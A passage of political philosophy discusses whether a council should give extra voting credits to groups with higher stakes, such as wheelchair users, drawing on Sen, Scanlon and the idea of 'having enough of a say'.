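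A council could use a cruder method, in the spirit of Sen's partial comparability, and give 400 credits to wheelchair users on a ballot about transport and access. Ann would then cast 11.5 votes on each issue and win the lift by 11.5 to 10. The council would need to know only that her stakes are much larger than most people's. But a wheelchair user who didn't care about buses would get the extra credits too, because the credits would reflect a judgement about what people in Ann's position need, which is closer to Scanlon's urgency than to the strength of her own wishes.

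Residents would also disagree about which groups should get extra credits. If they vote on that with equal credits, the outcome may depend on people who have little at stake. If they vote with unequal credits, somebody must already have chosen the weights. *Having Enough of a Say* argues that we can object to disenfranchisement on the grounds that everyone should have enough of a say, even if not an equal one. That view would allow a council to give some people extra credits without taking away anybody's fair share. The council would still have to decide how many credits are enough for Ann, and a sensible answer depends on how much she stands to lose compared with the people voting against her.
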